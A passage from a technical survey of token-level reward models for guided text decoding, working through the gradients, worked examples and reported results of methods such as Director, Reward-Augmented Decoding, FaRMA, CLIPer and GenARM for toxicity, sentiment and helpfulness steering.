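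$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_v}=\begin{cases}q_y-c & \text{if } v=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_y}=(q_y-c)\,\mathbf{h},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}}=(q_y-c)\,\mathbf{u}_y$$

The label therefore changes only one row of the head. It also changes the network below, which every output depends on. If a step of size $\eta$ acted directly on $\mathbf{h}$, the raw output for some other token $v$ would change by $-\eta\,(q_y-c)\,\mathbf{u}_v^\top\mathbf{u}_y$. The raw outputs for tokens with rows similar to the realised token's row would move in the same direction as its output, even though those tokens have no label.

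Any loss that uses only the scores of realised tokens gives zero gradient to the other outputs. With summed scores and a Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on a realised token's score is $-(1-p)$ in the preferred response and $1-p$ in the rejected one, instead of $q_y-c$.

Director's labels apply to single texts and not to pairs. For toxicity and contradiction they covered a whole utterance, and Arora and colleagues copied the label onto every token. As an illustration, suppose that "It is 5" has the label 1 and "It is 6" has the label 0, and that every output starts at 0.5:

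| Next token | Gradient from "It is 5" | Gradient from "It is 6" | Output that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| is | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | none | 1 |
| 6 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | none | none | anything |

The two gradients on a shared token cancel only when its output is 0.5. If the output for "It" were 0.8, the gradients would be −0.2 and 0.8, and training would lower the output. With summed Bradley-Terry scores, by contrast, the gradients on a shared opening cancel at any value, so the opening can keep whatever score it had.

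To write text, Director multiplies the two heads' probabilities and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

$$P(v)\propto P_{\text{LM}}(v)\,q_v^{\,\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the classifier affects the next-token probabilities. Suppose the language-model head gives "5" a probability of 0.75 and "6" a probability of 0.25, and the classifier gives them 0.8 and 0.3. With $\gamma=1$, the probability of "5" rises to 0.89. With $\gamma=5$, the value Arora and colleagues chose for their safety model, it rises to 0.998.

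The safety test used toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts for a chatbot with 400 million parameters, which tended to give toxic replies. A separate classifier measured the share of safe replies. The contradiction test measured the share of replies that didn't contradict the conversation. Times are in seconds per reply.

| Method | Safe | Time | Not contradictory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
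| Unguided chatbot | 0.607 | 0.23 | 0.770 | 0.20 |
| Ranking finished replies | 0.746 | 0.25 | 0.870 | 0.20 |
| FUDGE (one pass per candidate) | 0.628 | 1.99 | 0.880 | 7.35 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.32 | 0.921 | 0.19 |
| Director, frozen network | 0.775 | 0.52 | 0.914 | 0.24 |
| Director, other outputs pulled to 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.29 | 0.942 | 0.24 |

Like Director, FUDGE (2021) multiplies token probabilities by a classifier's output. FUDGE was 9 to 38 times slower than the unguided chatbot, even though it scored only the ten most likely candidates at each step. Director took about as long as the chatbot alone.

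The judging classifier was trained on the same safety datasets as Director's head, so the human ratings are better evidence. In 150 samples, people rated 107 of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 of the unguided chatbot's. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the chatbot's 17 times, with 66 ties. The safe replies were sometimes generic or off topic. The improvement also held for a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, where accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.862.

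Safety accuracy dropped from 0.903 to 0.775 when the shared network was frozen and only the head was trained, which shows how much the shared network contributes. In the frozen version, each row of the head learns only from positions where its own token occurred, and a rare token has few of those. Arora and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker classifier and suggest that extra layers in the head would recover some of the lost accuracy.

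### A default for the outputs without labels

In the example, the data don't constrain the output for "7", so it could take any value. With $\gamma=5$, an output of 0.9 instead of 0.5 multiplies the token's weight by $(0.9/0.5)^5$, or about 19.

Arora and colleagues' remedy is to add a squared-error loss that pulls the output for every token except the one that occurred toward 0.5. After "It is", the outputs would then be near 1 for "5", near 0 for "6" and near 0.5 for "7", so the unseen token would score between the good one and the bad one. The extra loss raised accuracy from 0.903 to 0.933 on safety and from 0.921 to 0.942 on contradiction. It didn't clearly help on repetition, where the labels already applied to single tokens because an automatic procedure had marked each token in a repeated phrase.

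### Reward-augmented decoding: one pass per candidate, made cheaper

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) kept the scalar head and reduced the computation in each pass. Appending a token doesn't change the representations of earlier tokens, so the system can store them and process only the new candidate. For a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates per step, the reward model processes 400 tokens. Without storage, it would process 4,200, even without counting the prompt.

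The remaining extra computation matters less when the reward model is much smaller than the language model. With a small reward model (GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters) and 20 candidates, Deng and Raffel estimate that guided decoding takes 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for a language model with 65 billion parameters. With a large reward model, the increase would be substantial even for a language model of that size.

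Their labels are grades between 0 and 1, such as the toxicity of a comment. The reward model learns to predict the grade $c$ of the whole text from every prefix, with more weight on later positions:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,(r_t-c)^2}{1+2+\dots+T},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t}=\frac{2t\,(r_t-c)}{1+2+\dots+T}$$

For "It is 5" with a grade of 1 and token scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the gradients are −0.27, −0.60 and −0.60. The gradients for "is" and "5" are equal because "is" has a smaller weight but a score further from the grade.

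If several texts begin with the same prefix, the best prediction for that prefix is a weighted average of their grades. The weights depend on the length of each text. "It is" has a weight of 2/6 in a three-token text but only 2/55 in a ten-token text. If the short text has a grade of 1 and the long one a grade of 0, the best prediction for "It is" is 0.90, compared with an unweighted average of 0.5.

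*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that the value of a prefix is an average over its possible continuations, whereas this kind of loss gives each prefix the reward of the one continuation in the data. Short prefixes that occur many times avoid this problem because training averages over their continuations. Most long prefixes occur once, so the network can average only over prefixes that it represents similarly. The paper instead fits an aggregate of the token scores to the reward and reports better value estimates. But an aggregate, like a sum of token scores, allows many different ways to divide the reward among the tokens.

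During decoding, the system scores only the $k$ most likely tokens and gives the reward a weight of $\beta$. Deng and Raffel tested this on prompts that can lead GPT-2 Large to generate toxic text. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score, then averaged these scores over the prompts. Guidance with $k=20$ and $\beta=100$ lowered this average from 0.384 to 0.148. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a larger language model, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. DExperts, an earlier guided-decoding method, lowered the average only to 0.201 and raised perplexity to 32.4.

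### Reward learning as filling in a matrix

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, asked whether a vocabulary-size head could replace all those passes. They treat the rewards as a matrix with one row for every prefix in the data and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Labelled text provides an entry only where that token followed that prefix. The model is trained to fit these entries, but decoding uses its predictions for tokens that never followed the prefix in the data.

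A vocabulary-size head can't produce every possible matrix of scores. Its scores for $N$ prefixes are the product of an $N\times d$ matrix of hidden representations and the head's $d\times|V|$ matrix, where $d$ is the width of the network and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The rank of this product, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, is at most $d$. A scalar head that reads each candidate has no such limit, because the candidate passes through all the network's layers before the head scores it.

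The logits of an ordinary language model have the same rank limit. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the output head also compresses the gradients that flow back into the network, which harms training. Murugan's *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) found that restricting those gradients further raised the loss, but the experiments didn't establish that the ordinary head is harmful.

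With most entries missing, a low rank might seem always sufficient. If each prefix occurs only once, every row has a single known entry, and copying that entry across its row gives a matrix of rank 1 that fits the data perfectly. Troshin and colleagues show that this doesn't hold in general. Suppose a system must allow certain full names and block others:

| First name | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
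| Ann | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The determinant is 1 whatever numbers replace the question marks, so the matrix has rank 3 and a head of width 2 can't reproduce it. The same construction works at any size. Troshin and colleagues built it with 1,024 names, more than the width of GPT-2 Small. The scalar head fitted the known entries with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while the vocabulary-size head's error stayed above 0.0001.

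The counterexample is weaker as an argument about guided decoding, which only needs good tokens to score above bad ones, not scores of exactly 1 and 0. If the score for first name $i$ and last name $j$ is $j-i+0.5$, every allowed pair in the table scores positive and every blocked pair scores negative, and the matrix of these scores has rank 2 at any size. A head that applies a logistic function to its outputs, like Director's, could scale these scores up to get as close to 1 and 0 as needed.

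Troshin and colleagues also estimated the rank that real data require. Matrices of rank 255, far below the network's width, reproduced the known entries of the toxicity data with a mean squared error of 0.00003 and those of the film and product reviews with an error of 0.0003. The scalar-head reward model could have used a higher rank, but its scores also had a rank below the width. A narrow head can therefore fit the known entries, but these results don't establish what the missing entries should be. Troshin and colleagues accept that some kinds of toxicity may need a higher rank.

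### A baseline for the prefix and a difference for each token

Their own head gives token $v$ the score

$$r(v)=\mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{h}^\top W\mathbf{e}_v$$

The first term is a baseline for the prefix, and the second is the difference the token makes. The vector $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the pretrained language model. Training changes only $\mathbf{w}$, $W$ and the network that produces $\mathbf{h}$. The embeddings stay frozen, so this head has no trainable row for any single token. Troshin and colleagues hoped that frozen embeddings would help it score tokens that didn't appear in training.

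At each position, training also picks one token at random from the vocabulary and pulls its difference from the baseline toward zero. Like Director's pull toward 0.5, this gives unseen tokens a default reward, but here the default depends on the prefix. If all the known continuations of an insulting prefix have a reward of 0.2, a default of 0.5 scores every unseen token above all of them. A default equal to the baseline treats an unseen token as making the prefix neither better nor worse. If every candidate gets the baseline, guidance adds the same number to all the logits and leaves the language model's next-token probabilities unchanged.

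Troshin and colleagues trained one version of this head directly on the labels, using Deng and Raffel's weighted squared loss, and another to reproduce the scores that Deng and Raffel's scalar-head model gives to the same texts. The table compares both versions with the scalar-head model when each guides GPT-2 Large with 20 candidates per step. The toxicity results use $\beta=100$. The sentiment task was to continue negative prompts positively, and its results use $\beta$ of 30, 40 and 50 from top to bottom, which gave similar shares of positive text.

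| Reward model | Passes per token | Toxicity | Perplexity | Positive text (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 20 | 0.149 | 12.6 | 43.9 | 17.4 |
| Vocabulary head, trained on scalar head's scores | 1 | 0.160 | 12.7 | 43.6 | 15.7 |
| Vocabulary head, trained on labels | 1 | 0.143 | 14.8 | 43.2 | 20.1 |

The version trained on the scalar head's scores does about as well as the scalar head on toxicity and slightly better on sentiment. The version trained on labels reaches the same levels of control, but its text is less fluent. Troshin and colleagues suggest that raw labels are a noisier target because the same short prefix occurs with different labels, so the model has to learn the average. The scalar head's scores already reflect this averaging. Removing the random-token pull, alone or together with the baseline, made the text slightly less fluent and left toxicity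 about the same.

Toxicity and sentiment are favourable cases for this design because single words often reveal them, so much of the reward matrix may depend only on the column, meaning the candidate next token. For a numerical answer, however, whether "5" or "6" is correct depends entirely on the prompt.

### Preference pairs with a vocabulary-size head

A vocabulary-size head can also learn from preference pairs. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, average the scores of the realised tokens in each response and put the two averages into a Bradley-Terry loss. Their aim is to make a frozen language model follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. A small added network compares the conversation so far with the system prompt and produces a vector $\mathbf{z}_t$, and the score of candidate $v$ is $\mathbf{z}_t^\top\mathbf{e}_v$, where $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the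 language model's own frozen output row for $v$. For a preferred response of $T$ tokens, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{z}_t}=-\frac{\beta\,(1-p)}{T}\,\mathbf{e}_{y_t}$$

where $\beta$ scales the difference between the averages. Each preferred token pulls the vector toward its own output row, and each rejected token pushes the vector away from its row.

On tests of system-prompt following, a language model scored responses from 1 to 5. The average score for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 3.25 to 3.95, compared with 3.74 for the strongest alternative. The average for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 3.91 to 4.32, compared with 4.18 for the strongest alternative. Part of the gain may come from a second signal that Kim and colleagues add in decoding, which is how much the system prompt changes the model's own logits.

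FaRMA, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, introduced, makes different use of the pairs. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the score of each response's last token. A second loss then ties the score of every earlier token to the best score available one step later. With $s_t$ for the score of the realised token at position $t$ and $s_{t+1}(v)$ for the score of candidate $v$ at the next position, the two losses are

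$$L_a=-\log\sigma(s_T^{w}-s_T^{l}),\qquad L_b=\tfrac12\Big(s_t-\max_v s_{t+1}(v)\Big)^2$$

Here $s_T^w$ and $s_T^l$ are the last-token scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Training alternates between the losses and takes the prefixes for $L_b$ from preferred responses. It treats the maximum as a fixed target, so the gradient at the realised token is $s_t-\max_v s_{t+1}(v)$. This loss would be impractical for a head that needs one pass per candidate, since each maximum would take a pass for every token in the vocabulary.

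Suppose training has brought the score of "5" after "It is" to 1 and the score of "6" to −1, and no other candidate scores higher than 1. Then $L_b$ pulls the score of "is" after "It" toward 1, and later does the same to the score of "It", so the preference spreads back to the start of the response one token at a time. Director would instead give "is" an output of 0.5, the average of its good and bad continuations.

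Rashid and colleagues prefer to score a prefix by its best continuation rather than by the average of its continuations. In their example, one prefix is equally likely to lead to a response worth 6 or one worth −6, and another always leads to a response worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a reward model that predicts averages scores the second prefix higher, even though only the first can lead to the response worth 6. They prove that, with unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, FaRMA never scores a prefix of the best response below any other prefix.

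The better choice depends on how strong the guidance is after the prefix. If it is strong enough to steer away from the continuation that scores −6, the best continuation's score is the right target. If it is weak, the language model reaches −6 about half the time, and the average reflects that risk correctly.

With limited data, the maximum again depends on unlabelled outputs, because it is taken over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never followed the prefix in training. If 50,000 scores are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true scores are all equal, the highest score will be about 0.42 too high. That error then becomes part of the target for the previous token. The standard precaution in reinforcement learning is to train two heads and use each to check the other's scores. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories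 for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such a pair of vocabulary-size heads, but FaRMA has only one.

In the experiments, FaRMA was fast and scored well. The table gives results for summaries of 100 Reddit posts. A separate response-level reward model scored the summaries, and the standard errors are between 0.14 and 0.19.

| Method | Reward | Reward-model calls per response | Total minutes |
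|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided language model | 0.98 | none | 2 |
| Response-level reward model applied to prefixes (ARGS) | 1.46 | 597 | 32 |
| Bradley-Terry loss on prefixes (PARGS) | 1.56 | 584 | 31 |
| Average reward of continuations (controlled decoding) | 1.15 | 603 | 29 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 33 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 53 | 5 |

CARDS calls the reward model less often than FaRMA but makes almost six times as many calls to the language model. With its adjustable reward threshold set higher, CARDS reached 2.16 in 45 minutes and 2.60 in 78. So FaRMA's advantage is that it reaches a higher reward in a given amount of time. In a dialogue test with 50 prompts, FaRMA scored 1.80 and CARDS 1.92, a difference well within the standard errors of nearly 0.2. Rashid and colleagues didn't compare FaRMA with the same head trained without $L_b$, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the second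 loss.

### Class probabilities for every candidate

CLIPer, from Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), scores each candidate token for six styles at once. It is meant to steer toward whatever a user wants, such as concise answers, playful ones or ones simple enough for a child, without a separate model for each. The classifier makes one pass over the prefix and produces a matrix with a row for every vocabulary token and a column for each style. A softmax makes each row add up to 1, so raising a token's "playful" score lowers its combined score for the other styles but doesn't lower the "playful" score of any other token.

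Each training text has one style label $c$, and the loss is the average of $-\log M_{y_t,c}$ over the text, where $M_{y_t,c}$ is the entry for the token that occurred and the labelled style. The gradient of each term with respect to the unnormalised score of style $k$ in that token's row is $M_{y_t,k}-1$ if $k$ is the labelled style and $M_{y_t,k}$ if it isn't. The gradient for all other rows is zero. If a token follows the same prefix equally often in all six styles, its entries settle at 1/6 each, which is this head's equivalent of Director's 0.5.

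During decoding, the system multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the token's style probability raised to a power, which was 0.8 in the single-style tests. Su and colleagues used a classifier with 160 million parameters to guide a language model with 7 billion. For single styles, the guided answers won 83% of comparisons with unguided ones, but only 53% against answers from the same language model when the prompt asked for the style. Prompting doesn't require a classifier, so guidance is mainly useful for preferences that people can't easily put into words, which these experiments didn't test.

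CLIPer won 75% of comparisons against models fine-tuned for one style when the judge was the reward model that had selected its training texts, but only 41% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Six doctoral students compared answers to 50 questions that combined three styles and preferred CLIPer to prompting 65% of the time.

### What a score for an unseen token rests on

Suppose the labelled data contain "It is 5" and "It is 6" but never "It is 7" or "It is five". All these models still score "7" and "five" after "It is". In Director, each of those scores depends on the token's row, which was trained on other prefixes, and on the shared network, which was changed by training on other tokens. A token that never occurs in the labelled data keeps its initial row, apart from any pull toward 0.5.

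In Troshin and colleagues' head, the source is the similarity between embeddings. Suppose that "5" occurs after "It is" and the gradient for its score is $g$. One step of size $\eta$ on $\mathbf{w}$ and $W$ changes the score of another candidate $v$ after the same prefix by

$$-\eta\,g\,\|\mathbf{h}\|^2\,(1+\mathbf{e}_5^\top\mathbf{e}_v)$$

The 1 comes from the baseline and changes every candidate's score equally, so only the second part affects the choice of token. If the embeddings have length 1 and both "five" and "7" have a similarity of 0.7 to "5", each gets 70% of the token-specific change that "5" gets. This is right for "five", which means the same thing as "5", but wrong for "7", because embeddings reflect which tokens occur in similar contexts, and digits do so whether or not they answer the question. Training can still separate "5" from "7" through the prefix, but it needs examples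 with similar prefixes where one digit is right and another is wrong.

A simple protection is to score only tokens to which the language model already assigns high probability, as Deng and Raffel, Troshin and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all do. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) gives the same reason for a similar limit on normalised heads: small preference datasets may leave the scores of unlikely, unseen tokens badly fitted.

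Troshin and colleagues' results suggest that the limit on candidates matters more when steering is stronger. At moderate steering, with $\beta=50$, raising the limit from 20 candidates to 40 increased perplexity in the toxicity test by about 3 points for all three models. With $\beta=300$, perplexity rose from 19 to 30 for the scalar head and from 46 to 83 for the vocabulary-size head trained on labels. Part of the increase would occur with any reward model, because the extra candidates are less likely tokens. But perplexity rose only from 25 to 32 for the vocabulary-size head trained on the scalar head's scores. The head's shape therefore can't fully explain the label-trained head's larger increase, and the noisier targets probably account for much of it.

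Data with two known entries in the same row of the reward matrix would address the problem more directly. Feng and colleagues' translation pairs provide this because the two translations in each pair share a prefix and diverge at one token. Most preference pairs diverge early, and after that each response usually supplies only one entry per row.

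## Using a second language model's log probabilities as rewards

Unlike a head with free scores, a head with a softmax also trains the outputs for tokens that didn't occur. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, built a reward model with such a head, and researchers were still extending it in 2026. The reward model is an ordinary language model with its usual output layer, and the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the log probability that this second model gives it:

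$$r(x,y)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the reward model's next-token distribution and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the totals, with a scale factor $\beta_r$:

$$L=-\log p,\qquad p=\sigma\big(\beta_r\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

No reference model enters this loss, unlike in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model itself on the pairs.

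During guided decoding, the system multiplies the frozen language model's probability for each candidate $v$ by the reward model's probability, raised to a power:

$$\tilde\pi(v)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\,\pi_r(v)^{1/\beta}$$

As with FaRMA, from Rashid and colleagues, one pass through the reward model covers the whole vocabulary.

### The gradient through the softmax

Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ at some position and $\pi_v$ for its probability. The log probability of the realised token $y$ is $z_y-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_v$ is $\mathbb{1}[v=y]-\pi_v$, where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the realised token and 0 for every other token. For a position in the preferred response, the gradient of the loss is therefore

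$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=-\beta_r\,(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y]-\pi_v\big)$$

A position in the rejected response has the same gradient with the opposite sign. Multiplying the position's gradient by the hidden representation gives the gradient for the head's row for token $v$.

Suppose that after "It is" the reward model gives "5" a probability of 0.3 and "6" a probability of 0.4, and that $\beta_r=1$. The rewards for "It" and "is" are the same in both responses, so the score difference is $\log 0.3-\log 0.4=-0.29$. The probability of the label is 0.43 and the prediction error is 0.57. The logits after "It is" get these gradients:

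| Logit | From "It is 5" | From "It is 6" | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.17 | −0.57 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| All other tokens together | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |

The update changes only the logits for the two competing tokens, "5" and "6", and leaves the logit for "7" unchanged. Both responses have the same prefix, so both log probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels and leaves a difference of $z_5-z_6$. Where the responses diverge, the loss is therefore the same as for a head with free scores. A step of size 0.1 on the logits raises the probability of "5" to 0.32 and lowers that of "6" to 0.38.

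After that point the prefixes differ, so the normalising terms no longer cancel. Suppose both responses continue with a comma, and in both the reward model gives the comma a probability of 0.8 and a full stop 0.15. The prediction error is still 0.57. After "5", the gradient is −0.11 for the comma and 0.09 for the full stop, and every other token in the vocabulary gets a small positive gradient. After "6", the signs reverse. Training therefore changes every row of the head, although nobody compared a comma with a full stop. In the preferred response, it lowers the logit of each alternative token in proportion to the token's probability, even if that token would have been just as good. It raises the logits of all the alternatives in the rejected response, including bad ones.

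The factor $1-\pi_y$ also makes the gradient on a token's logit smaller when the token is more predictable. A token in the response with a probability of 0.99 gets only a hundredth of the gradient it would get with a free-score head. This is often sensible, because the end of a half-written word rarely decides which response is better. But a token's reward mixes its quality with its predictability. An unusual word with a probability of 0.01 has a reward of −4.6 even if it is exactly the right word. In the paper's illustration, "respect" and "kind" have high rewards in a harmless answer, and "ignore" and "cruel" have low ones in a harmful answer, but this can't show whether the rewards reflect quality or predictability.

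Length also matters, because no token's reward can be positive. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token response has a total reward of −35 and a 100-token response has a total of −69. With $\beta_r=1$, the model would assign a probability of almost 1 to the shorter response being better. With 0.05, the value Xu and colleagues used in their main comparison, that probability would be 0.85. Training on the preference labels then has to correct the remaining bias toward shorter responses.

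### Why any response-level reward fits this form

A sum of log probabilities looks like a severe restriction on a reward. Xu and colleagues prove that for complete responses it costs nothing. Take any reward $r(x,y)$ and turn it into a distribution over responses with a softmax:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{z}e^{r(x,z)}},\qquad \log\pi_r(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\log\sum_{z}e^{r(x,z)}$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. If the only possible responses were "It is 5" with a reward of 2 and "It is 6" with a reward of 0, the log probabilities would be −0.13 and −2.13, and the gap would still be 2. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap in reward between responses to the same prompt. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty also stays the same, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses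 are better. The chain rule of probability splits any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities, which are what the reward model outputs.

The form is also unique. If two log-probability rewards differed by some $f(x)$, one distribution would be $e^{f(x)}$ times the other. Both distributions must sum to 1, so $f(x)=0$. The same argument works for any positive scale factor.

The proof also shows that the ideal probability of $v$ after a prefix is the sum of $e^{r}$ over responses that continue the prefix with $v$, divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all responses with that prefix. An ideal token reward would therefore account for the completions that could follow the token. But these sums don't weight completions by how likely the frozen language model is to write them.

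### What token-by-token sampling leaves out

The theorem is about the distribution over complete responses that results from combining the two models:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\pi_r(y)^{1/\beta}$$

GenARM samples from a different distribution, because it applies the product at each token and rescales there. To match $\pi^*$, the sampler would have to multiply the weight of each candidate by one more factor:

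$$F(v)=\sum_{c}\pi_{\text{base}}(c)\,\pi_r(c)^{1/\beta}$$

The sum runs over all continuations $c$ that could follow $v$, and both probabilities are conditional on the prefix and $v$. It measures how much the two models agree on which continuations are likely. There are too many continuations to compute the sum exactly.

Suppose a response consists of an opening, "It" or "The", and an ending, right or wrong. Both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. After "The", both give the right ending a probability of 0.9. After "It", the reward model still gives it 0.9, but the frozen model gives it only 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the products for the endings are:

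| Opening | Right ending | Wrong ending | Sum, $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Responses sampled from the whole-response distribution begin with "The" 82% of the time and end correctly 90% of the time. The token-by-token sampler doesn't use $F$ to choose the first word, so its responses begin with "It" half the time and end correctly only 74% of the time.

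Xu and colleagues move from the first distribution to the second by noting that the product resembles known methods for decoding from several language models. Their appendix proves the theorem above but doesn't bound the difference between the two distributions. It then interprets the token rewards as advantages, based on earlier work with a different preference model, in which people compare responses by regret. Under this interpretation, each token reward does account for the future, but it assumes that the best policy for the learned reward will finish the sentence, rather than the frozen model that has to. So the claim that GenARM can provably guide a model to any distribution a response-level reward could reach holds for $\pi^*$ but not for the text that GenARM samples.

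Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for reward models that score prefixes in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. When sampling with such a model, the next-token probabilities are the ratio of an optimal policy for prefixes of length $t$ to another for prefixes of length $t-1$. In general, no single policy optimised for complete responses gives the same probabilities.

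How much the gap matters in practice is an empirical question, and Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested it in a similar setting. They combine copies of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward, to predict the policy that training on a mixture of those rewards would produce. Their decoder also multiplies and rescales at every token. If $Z_t$ is the number it divides by at step $t$, the two distributions are related exactly by

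$$\pi_{\text{whole}}(y)=\pi_{\text{token}}(y)\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant for the prompt. Weighting the decoder's samples by $\prod_t Z_t$ therefore corrects them. In the example above, the correction would give a response beginning with "The" 4.6 times the weight of one beginning with "It".

Hamidieh and colleagues drew 64 responses to each of 16 prompts for three reward mixtures at two guidance strengths. The correction barely changed the reward, and in all six settings it moved the distribution further from the policy that reinforcement learning produced. Local rescaling was evidently not the limiting factor in these settings. But the rewards measured properties such as vocabulary diversity and readability, to which every stretch of text contributes a little. A task in which an early word commits the model to a wrong answer would be a harder test.

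### The experiments with GenARM

The main comparison used HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogues in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The frozen model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on the preferred responses, and GenARM's reward model and the DPO baseline both started from it. Each method answered 300 test prompts in at most 128 tokens, and GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. The percentages count a tie as half a win.

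| Method | Against DPO (%) | GenARM against it (%) | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9 | 69.4 | 7.74 |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7 | 69.2 | 130.53 |
| CARDS | 41.9 | 57.3 | 87.09 |
| GenARM | 51.4 | – | 7.28 |

With 300 prompts, the sampling error is almost 3 points, so GenARM and DPO are effectively tied, but GenARM's lead over ARGS is much larger than the error. ARGS applies a response-level reward model to unfinished responses, and Rashid and colleagues prove that the scores for these can take any value. Transfer-Q tries to avoid this problem by extending each of ten candidates before scoring it, which makes it 18 times slower than GenARM. To save time, it extends them by only 20 tokens, so it still mostly scores unfinished text.

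GenARM was barely faster than ARGS, which scored ten candidates per step, so the quality of its guidance is a better argument for the softmax head than speed. The head also adds little training time, with GenARM taking 12,162 seconds to train compared with 11,722 for a response-level reward model. Unlike GenARM, a DPO model needs no second model during decoding.

Some of GenARM's gain could come from the act of multiplying the two models' probabilities. The reward model starts as a copy of the frozen model, so before any training, with $\beta=1$, the product is the square of the frozen model's probabilities. After renormalizing, 0.75 for "5" and 0.25 for "6" become 0.9 and 0.1. This makes likely tokens likelier, as lowering the sampling temperature does, and it can improve answers without any information about preferences.

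#### A small reward model for a large language model

The frozen model can be much larger than the reward model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared the results with published DPO versions of all three. On AlpacaEval 2, with the unguided 7-billion-parameter model as the opponent, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the difference between the unguided model and the DPO model without training the large model.

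ARGS did worse than GenARM at every size. With its usual reward weight of 1.5, it produced gibberish on these longer answers, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4. GenARM also beat a baseline that generated 16 complete answers and kept the one with the highest response-level reward.

GenARM's results are weaker when the opponent is GPT-4. At 70 billion parameters, it recovered a little over 60% of the difference with a correction for answer length, and 50% without it. On the length-corrected measure, choosing the best of 16 answers beat GenARM and even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to this baseline's short answers, which the correction favours when the opponent writes long ones, and point out that GenARM won the direct comparisons. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of opponent. The baseline also requires the large model to generate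 16 answers.

#### Steering by two objectives

With one reward model per objective, a user can change the balance between objectives without retraining:

$$\tilde\pi(v)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(v)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much objective $i$ counts. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels, both from the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K dataset, and used the two together to guide Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared the guided and unguided models' answers to 500 prompts, separately for each objective. GenARM achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than averaging the weights of two DPO models. It performed about as well as reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for each balance between the objectives.

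When asked how to post a tweet that appears to come from the president, the DPO model trained for helpfulness gave instructions, and the one trained for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal weights advised against it and suggested a parody account.

The weights are hard to interpret, however, because the two reward models' scores seem to have been on different scales. Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness exponent between 0 and 1 but the harmlessness exponent between 0 and 5, and they trained the two models with very different scale factors.

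### Several preferences in one reward model

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate reward models with a single model that takes the objectives' weights as an input. Training draws random weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, conditions the model on them, and minimises the weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry losses for the $k$ objectives.

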